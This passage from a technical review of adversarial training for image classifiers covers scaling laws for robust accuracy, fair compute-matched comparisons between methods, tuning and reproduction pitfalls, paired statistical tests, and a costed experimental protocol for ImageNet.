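Their exponent also has only one significant digit, and their fit (R² = 0.76) is looser than the other study's. Any exponent from 0.005 to 0.015 would round to 0.01, so ten times the compute could add from 0.7 to 2.1 points at 60% accuracy. This makes the law too imprecise to correct a comparison between two methods, although it does indicate small returns.

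Both studies conclude that larger runs alone won't solve the problem, and that more or better data makes compute more useful. Their findings are not fully independent, because both used WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and they share an author, Bhavya Kailkhura. The same group has since turned to compute at test time. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies whether longer reasoning makes vision-language models more robust.

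### What carries over to ImageNet

Bartoldson and colleagues say that vision transformers on ImageNet still need testing. Debenedetti and colleagues considered ImageNet impractical because one long run with a large WideResNet already took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs.

The compute rule is the easiest part to adapt. The ViT-B/16 run in the section on training costs uses a network with 87 million parameters and needs 35 billion FLOPs per forward pass and 13 passes per image, which gives FLOPs ≈ 5,200ND. The constant should be similar for other ViTs with the same patch size, resolution and number of attack steps, but it changes if any of these change.

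The constants fitted on CIFAR-10 probably don't apply to ImageNet. In Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch ImageNet runs, increasing a ConvNeXt from 29 to 89 million parameters raised robust accuracy by 6.9 points, while the CIFAR-10 formula predicts 1.9. Increasing a ViT from 23 to 87 million parameters raised it by 8.6 points, while the formula predicts 2.3. These results suggest that network size matters considerably more on ImageNet, but they aren't a proper test of the formula because the networks started from pretrained weights and the attacker had a different limit.

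The data term describes the effect of adding new images, but a 100-epoch run on ImageNet shows the network the same 1.28 million photographs a hundred times. Fitting a comparable law for ImageNet would require tens of millions of generated images or a large web collection.

AdvXL provides some results on how accuracy changes with compute on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 for 200 epochs at various resolutions and then for 20 epochs at full resolution. The accuracies are for a 20-step PGD attack, so they are higher than AutoAttack would give:

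| Resolution in the first stage | Relative compute | Clean | Robust, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 1.0 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 160×160 | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| 112×112 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 96×96 | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |

Raising image resolution from 112 to 224 pixels takes four times the compute and adds 2.0 points of robust accuracy. Using three attack steps instead of one in the short second stage raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5%, but the same change in the first stage doubled that stage's compute and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. A scaling law fitted to runs that use compute inefficiently would understate the possible returns from more compute. This may have happened in the CIFAR-10 study that found weaker returns.

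This experiment varies resolution and attack steps with the network and dataset fixed, so it can't show the best balance between parameters and images. The results for the largest AdvXL models don't show it either, because several factors change at once.

The ICCV 2025 paper *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* comes closer to the missing study. It varies the amount of synthetic data and the size of the network on ImageNet, and reports 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about half a point above AdvXL's 71.0%. It also reports that the loss oscillates during training, which leads to overfitting, and proposes ways to reduce the oscillation. If such instability is common at this scale, anyone fitting a scaling law for ImageNet would first have to remove it, because a smooth formula can't describe runs that overfit unpredictably.

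The result is good evidence that synthetic data and larger networks can raise robust accuracy on ImageNet well above the previous section's figure of about 55%. But a high score alone doesn't give the exponents or the compute-optimal size, and testers still have no ImageNet counterpart to the formula above for adjusting for compute.

Such a study wouldn't necessarily need more compute than the CIFAR-10 study, which used over 10²² FLOPs. That is enough for about 170 ImageNet runs like the 100-epoch ViT-B/16 run, or roughly 23,000 hours on one H100, not counting the compute needed to generate the images.

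### Training data and black-box robustness

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied ImageNet at a much larger scale but measured a different kind of robustness. They compared 36 existing models, including ResNet, ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt, CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with training sets ranging from 1.2 million to 22 billion images.

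They used six kinds of black-box attack:

- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two families of geometric masks laid over the image
- manipulations with objects from COCO, another image dataset
- the blurs, noise and other corruptions of ImageNet-C
- the drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet-R

None of these follows the model's gradients or stays within a perturbation bound, and many of the changes are easy to see. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change.

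Taken separately, ten times as much training data went with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually also have more training data (the correlation is 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they got

$$\text{success rate (\%)}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

The effect of data is much smaller when the fit includes model size. Going from the smallest training set to the largest lowers the predicted success rate by about 2 points in the joint formula, compared with 13.5 points in the fit without model size.

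Data may matter more than this comparison suggests, because the models also differ in architecture, training objective and image quality, and nobody varied the amount of data alone. DINOv2-G had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data did almost as well. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as a sign that careful selection can matter more than quantity. That fits the role of FID in the CIFAR-10 formula, but DINOv2 also uses a different training method.

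These figures can't be used to adjust AutoAttack scores, because a model can handle masks and blur well and still fail against gradient-based attacks. The study also did no adversarial training, apart from a separate experiment with masks on ResNet-50s. Zimmerli and colleagues name gradient-based attacks as the next step for testing whether their trends hold more widely.

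## Designing a fair comparison

No formula exists yet for correcting an ImageNet score for compute, so a tester has to deal with training budgets in the design of the experiment. Results on CIFAR-10 show how much this can matter. Huang, Chen and Lin list what the IKL loss and their own alignment loss added to adversarial training in several settings. Gains are in points of AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255:

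| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Baseline | Gain from IKL | Gain from alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 200 | 55.27% | 1.88 | 2.44 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35% | — | 0.74 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 66.41% | — | 1.27 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31% | — | 0.72 |

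IKL adds 1.88 points of robust accuracy without generated images and 0.44 with 20 million of them. It also removes a smaller share of the baseline's errors with generated images, 1.3% instead of 4.2%, so the smaller gain isn't explained by the better baseline having fewer errors to remove. IKL raises clean accuracy by 0.7 points without generated images but lowers it by 0.3 with them. It therefore looks like a clear improvement when training uses only real images, but is a small trade-off between robust and clean accuracy when 20 million generated images are added.

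The training budget may not account for the whole drop, because the run without generated images used a different WideResNet. When the network stays the same, the gain from alignment still shrinks, but by less, from 0.74 to 0.55 points on WideResNet-28-10 and from 1.27 to 0.72 on ViT-B/2. With 20 million images, alignment adds more than twice as much to the ViT as to the WideResNet, so a gain measured on one network doesn't reliably predict the gain on another. The method also varies slightly, since Huang, Chen and Lin use a second set of diffusion features per image in their CIFAR-10 runs with more than a million generated images.

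A longer schedule can produce gains of the same size. With a million generated images, training DM-AT for 800 epochs instead of 400 raised robust accuracy by 0.61 points without any change in method. Researchers who trained their own method for 800 epochs and compared it with the 400-epoch baseline would credit those 0.61 points to the method. Alignment reached 64.09% robust accuracy after 400 epochs, about the same as DM-AT after 800 (63.96%), and lengthened training by only about 4%.

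### What to hold equal

Each way of matching two methods answers a different question, and most of them favour someone:

| Held equal | Question it answers | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | Does the method help when both networks see the same number of images? | Methods that do more work per image |
| FLOPs | Which method gets more robustness from the same arithmetic? | Methods with costs outside the count, such as a pretrained helper network |
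| GPU-hours | What will this machine produce in the same time? | Methods with fast code for that card |
| Nothing, with each method at its best setting | How high can each method go? | Groups with the most compute, and methods with the most settings to tune |
| A range of compute for each method | At which training budgets is the method better, and how much compute does it save? | No method, if testers tune both at every point |

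Training both methods for **equal epochs** is the easiest design but the least informative about compute. PGD training with three attack steps takes 80% more compute per image than with one, so the three-step run would have a large advantage. The design is fair when both methods use nearly the same compute per image, as when comparing two losses with the same attack.

Giving both methods **equal FLOPs** removes that advantage, but the tester still has to divide the compute between network size and data. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the earlier CIFAR-10 record by 0.9 points at the same training compute, with the same loss, mainly by training a smaller network on more images. They could also match the old record with 20% fewer training FLOPs. If only one method gets a good balance of network size and data, the comparison measures the balance. Using the same network and the same mix of images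 for both methods avoids this.

**Equal GPU-hours** suits someone choosing a method for a particular machine. Alignment makes ImageNet training about 13% longer, so a run with alignment should last 88 epochs if the baseline lasts 100. Singh and colleagues' runs allow a rough estimate of how much the extra training time would help. Going from 50 to 300 epochs added 2.1 points to a ConvNeXt-T and 4.8 to a ViT-S. If every doubling of training length added the same amount, 13% more training would add about 0.1 points to the ConvNeXt and 0.3 to the ViT. The ConvNeXt gain is negligible next to the 2.08 points that alignment added to ConvNeXt-B with generated images, but the ViT gain is about half of the 0.65 points that alignment added to ViT-B.

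**Comparing each method at its best setting** is roughly what a leaderboard does, since people submit their strongest model. This helps someone choose a robust model to download, but it is weak evidence of which method is better, because the training budgets can differ by a factor of fifty.

The most informative design plots accuracy against training compute for both the method and the baseline. The vertical gap between the curves is the accuracy gain at a given training budget, and the horizontal gap shows how much more compute the baseline would need to reach the same accuracy. For alignment with a million generated images, the gain is 0.74 points, and the baseline would need about twice the compute to match it.

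The points on a curve of robustness against training budget have to come from separate, complete runs. The learning rate reaches its lowest value only at the end of a run, so a checkpoint from epoch 50 of a 200-epoch run usually scores lower than the final checkpoint of a 50-epoch run.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues tested 16 models, most of them defended, with 15 attack methods and found that the ranking could change with ε or with the number of attack steps. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, an ensemble called ADP kept 56.0% accuracy under a one-step attack, compared with 36.6% for a certified defence. Under an attack with many small steps, ADP kept 12.2% and the certified defence 34.3%. They therefore plotted accuracy against both ε and attack strength. A ranking at one training budget can be misleading in the same way, which is a reason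 to plot robustness against training budget as well.

### Weak baselines and unequal tuning

Matching compute doesn't help if one of the methods is badly tuned. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, introduce a method, SIP-AT, that leaves the most important parts of each training image unperturbed. They trained every method on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with the same batch size and learning rate, and ran each one five times. These are some of their AutoAttack results at 8/255:

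| Method | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 28.40 ± 0.22% | 45.52 ± 0.62% |
| TRADES | 25.14 ± 0.13% | 26.74 ± 0.06% |
| SIP-AT | 35.10 ± 0.29% | 36.50 ± 0.37% |

On the ResNet-18, SIP-AT scores 6.7 points higher than PGD training. However, ten-step PGD gave a ResNet-18 45.97% in the comparison of fast training methods described earlier, which is almost 18 points more than PGD training scores here and well above SIP-AT. On the WideResNet in the same table, SIP-AT scores 9.0 points lower than PGD training.

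The TRADES result is even harder to believe, because TRADES usually scores close to PGD training but here it is almost 19 points behind on the WideResNet. The shared schedule probably doesn't suit it. Giving every method identical settings is unfair because it favours whichever method happens to work well with them. Repeating the runs didn't reveal the problem, since all five TRADES runs gave similar scores that were probably far too low.

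SIP-AT's epoch count also leaves out the training of a second network. Redgrave and Czajka used an adversarially trained WideResNet-34 to find the important parts of the CIFAR images, so even the ResNet-18 runs depended on a larger robust network. The compute for training that network belongs in SIP-AT's total, unless the tester already has the network for another reason.

It is fairer to give each method the same number of tuning trials and use the best settings found for each. The trials should cover the learning rate for both methods, because its best value can change with the loss and, as Bartoldson and colleagues found, with the training budget. Reusing settings from a short run could therefore understate how well a method performs at a larger training budget.

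Huang, Chen and Lin first tuned the strength of their alignment loss only on CIFAR-100, but the same value later gave the best robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 ViT with 20 million generated images. This makes it unlikely that the gains depend on careful tuning of the new loss, but it doesn't show that the baselines performed as well as they could.

Tuning can also raise a method's score by chance. Suppose ten settings are equally good and scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of the ten will score about 0.46 points above their average. If the new method gets ten trials and the baseline gets one, this gap can look like a small improvement. Scores from retraining the chosen setting with new random seeds don't have this bias.

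### Copied numbers and failed reproductions

Huang, Chen and Lin saved a lot of compute by copying the scores of some CIFAR-10 baselines from earlier papers. Their own results are averages over three runs, but the copied scores are single figures with no spread, and it is unclear whether they come from typical runs or the best ones. On ImageNet they trained the baselines themselves, three times each, so those comparisons are more trustworthy.

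Retraining the baseline is also risky, because the new model may perform worse than the published one. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, which was trained on a million generated images and reached 63.58%, but their own network reached only 59.92%. They wrote the training code from scratch, guided by the papers and the released code, and matched the loss, the attack steps, the activation function, the 400 epochs and the weight averaging. They also followed another programmer's advice about when to update the network's normalisation statistics.

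They take this to suggest that leading methods may depend on small details of the training setup, though a mistake that several checks missed is also possible. The 3.7-point shortfall is larger than most of the gains in the table at the start of this section. If researchers add a new method to code with such a shortfall and compare it with the published 63.58%, a real improvement of three points would look like a loss. If they compare it with their own 59.92%, any gain may come only from repairing whatever went wrong.

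The safest approach is to reproduce a published baseline before testing anything new, then run the baseline and the new method in the same code. Scores copied from the baseline's paper are still useful for checking that the reproduction is reasonable, and a results table should mark them as copied.

### Starting weights and checkpoints

A method can help a network trained from random weights much more than one that starts from good pretrained weights. In Huang, Chen and Lin's ImageNet experiments, alignment added 2.2 points to a ViT-B/16 trained from random weights and 0.65 to one that started from DINOv3. The two methods in a comparison should always start from the same weights. If the claim is general, testing a second set of starting weights is worth the compute.

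The choice of checkpoint can also bias a comparison. Debenedetti and colleagues stopped training early based on PGD accuracy on a subset of the test images, so their final scores are probably slightly too high. This bias would largely cancel between two similar methods, but it is larger for a method whose robust accuracy varies more between epochs, because more of its best checkpoint's score is luck. Redgrave and Czajka avoided the problem by setting aside 10% of the training images for choosing the checkpoint. On ImageNet, 10,000 images, less than 1% of the training set, are enough.

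### A paired test

Two models tested on the same images tend to fail on many of the same ones, and a paired test accounts for this overlap. The tester attacks each model separately, starting from the same unmodified images. Reusing images altered to fool one model would be unfair to that model, because they are usually less effective against the other.

Suppose AutoAttack gives these results on 5,000 ImageNet images:

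| | Baseline robust | Baseline broken |
|---|---|---|
| New method robust | 2,600 | 210 |
| New method broken | 160 | 2,030 |

The new method has 2,810 robust images (56.2%) and the baseline has 2,760 (55.2%), a difference of 1.0 points. Only the 370 images on which the models disagree say anything about which is better. If the models were equally robust, each would win about 185 of these. With $b=210$, $c=160$ and $n=5{,}000$, the difference and its 95% interval are

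$$\frac{b-c}{n}\ \pm\ \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}\;=\;1.0\pm0.75\ \text{points}$$

The interval excludes zero, so chance in the choice of test images probably doesn't explain the difference. If the tester knew only the two percentages and treated them as independent, the interval would be ±1.9 points and the comparison would be inconclusive. This is a good reason to save the result for every image and to prefer baselines with released weights.

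The test compares two trained networks rather than the two methods, and the same method could produce a better or worse network with another random seed. If the standard deviation across runs is 0.3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two methods' averages is about ±0.7 points with three runs per method and about ±0.4 points with five.

For Huang, Chen and Lin's ImageNet results with generated images, the same calculation gives a gain from alignment of 2.1 ± 0.4 points for ConvNeXt-B and 0.65 ± 0.44 points for ViT-B. The ViT-B gain is probably real but could be as small as 0.2 points. These intervals cover only the variation between training runs, so a convincing improvement should also pass the paired test on the images.

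### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

A comparison of two robust models doesn't show how much clean accuracy both gave up. In VanillaBench (July 2026), Bunzel compares the models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The 30 ImageNet models average 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy. How large the loss looks depends on the reference:

| Ordinary reference | Its clean accuracy | Average loss |
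|---|---|---|
| Best model on a public leaderboard | 91.00% | 17.88 points |
| Median model on that leaderboard | 82.60% | 9.48 points |
| Same architecture | 83.12% (median) | 8.52 points |

The comparison with the best model is misleading, because it mixes the accuracy lost to robustness with the effects of network size and training data. Bunzel also gives a reference for models trained without extra data, but its best ImageNet score is 91.00%, the same as the overall best. That score belongs to CoCa, which its makers describe as an image-text model. ImageNet-1k contains no captions, so CoCa was almost certainly trained on outside data, and the leaderboard's label for extra data is probably wrong. The two references are also identical on the three CIFAR leaderboards, which suggests that filtering by this label has little effect on the reference scores.

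The figure captions contain another error. They give the median of the ten best ordinary ImageNet models as 93.58%, which is higher than the best model's score in the tables.

The 8.52-point figure is the most useful of these, but it is still approximate. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from model collections and papers with different training recipes. Bunzel counts all 30 ImageNet matches as exact, but pairs convolutional-stem networks with their standard versions. The individual differences range from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

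Bunzel recommends that robustness papers routinely report the loss of clean accuracy. The best-controlled way to measure this loss is to train one ordinary network with the same architecture, starting weights, images and number of epochs as the robust one. Training the ordinary network takes less than half the compute of PGD training with two attack steps.

### A protocol for three training budgets

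Suppose a group has a new training loss that makes each epoch 13% longer, and wants to know whether it improves the robustness of a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet at 4/255. A strong baseline is Singh and colleagues' recipe, which uses PGD training with two attack steps, heavy augmentation and starting weights from an ordinary ImageNet-1k classifier. The estimates below assume the same speed as Huang, Chen and Lin's 133-hour run on H100 cards, so the group should first time a few epochs to check this.

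| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline epochs | 25 | 75 | 225 |
| Epochs with the new loss | 22 | 66 | 199 |
| FLOPs per baseline run | 7.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 7.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPU-hours per run | 18 | 54 | 162 |
| Tuning trials per method | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Final runs per method | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPU-hours for both methods | 470 | 970 | 1,620 |

1. **Reproduce the baseline.** Singh and colleagues' ViT-B reached 50.0% after 50 epochs. One run of that recipe should come within about a point of this. If it doesn't, the group should find out why before going further.
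2. **Fix everything except the loss.** Both methods use the same network, starting weights, images, augmentation and resolution. The group sets aside 10,000 training images for tuning and for choosing checkpoints.
3. **Tune both methods equally.** At the small training budget, each method gets eight trials over its learning rate and its own settings. The baseline's trials can include TRADES, with fewer epochs to keep the compute equal. The later trials search near the best earlier settings. Targeted APGD on 2,000 of the held-out images is a safer way to choose between trials than a short PGD test, because the losses differ.
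4. **Retrain with new seeds.** The final runs use the chosen settings, and the group reports all of them, including any that fail.
5. **Evaluate once.** Every final model goes through the full AutoAttack on the 5,000 RobustBench images, and the group saves the result for each image. If the method adds a component to the finished network, the group also designs an attack on that component.
6. **Check the starting weights.** Three medium runs per method from another set of weights, such as DINOv3, show whether the gain depends on them. One ordinary run at the medium length gives the loss of clean accuracy.

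The plan, including the extra checks and AutoAttack, takes about 3,500 GPU-hours, a little over half of what Huang, Chen and Lin used for all their experiments.

A results table might look like this. The numbers are invented, and the intervals cover the variation between training runs:

| Training budget | Method | Runs | Clean | Robust | Difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | baseline | 5 | 72.1 ± 0.2% | 48.1 ± 0.3% | |
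| Small | new loss | 5 | 72.3 ± 0.2% | 49.6 ± 0.3% | +1.5 ± 0.4 |
| Medium | baseline | 5 | 73.6 ± 0.2% | 50.9 ± 0.3% | |
| Medium | new loss | 5 | 73.7 ± 0.2% | 51.8 ± 0.3% | +0.9 ± 0.4 |
| Large | baseline | 3 | 74.6 ± 0.2% | 52.6 ± 0.3% | |
| Large | new loss | 3 | 74.5 ± 0.2% | 52.9 ± 0.3% | +0.3 ± 0.7 |

The published version should also give the epochs, FLOPs, GPU-hours, GPU type and number of tuning trials for each row, as well as the paired test results.

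In this example, the new loss helps at the small and medium training budgets, and the result at the large one is inconclusive. The gain in points shrinks as the budget grows because the baseline's curve flattens. Interpolating between the baseline's scores shows that the baseline would need about 1.8 times the compute to match the new loss at both the small and medium budgets, so the relative saving in compute doesn't shrink between them. A group that reported only points would conclude that the method stops being useful sooner than it does.

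Other results would support different claims:

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Better at all three training budgets, with every interval above zero | The loss improves this network over this range of compute |
| Better only at the small one | The loss saves compute in short runs |
| Worse at the small one, better at the large one | The loss needs long training to pay off |
| More robust but lower clean accuracy | A trade-off, until the group has tried a larger ε or β for the baseline |
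| No gain from the other starting weights | The loss may only supply what better pretraining already gives |
| Interval includes zero | No demonstrated difference, and the interval shows how large a gain is still possible |

None of these results would show that the loss works on other architectures. For that, the group would have to repeat at least the medium comparison on a ConvNeXt.

### If only one training budget is affordable

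A smaller group can run just the medium comparison, with four tuning trials and three final runs per method. It should then use its remaining compute for three baseline runs with twice as many epochs. The total is about 1,080 GPU-hours, roughly a third of the full plan.

If the new loss at 75 epochs matches the baseline at 150, it improves robustness about as much as doubling the compute, as alignment did on CIFAR-10. If it beats the 75-epoch baseline but falls well short of the 150-epoch one, it helps, but someone with spare compute could gain more by training for longer. In either case, any claim of improvement should include the training budget, because the experiment can't show whether the gain would persist in a much longer run.

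If 1,080 GPU-hours is still too much, moving to the small training budget is better than dropping the tuning or the repeated runs. At that budget, eight trials and five final runs per method, plus three baseline runs of double length, take about 580 GPU-hours. The result then applies only to short runs, where new methods may show their largest gains.
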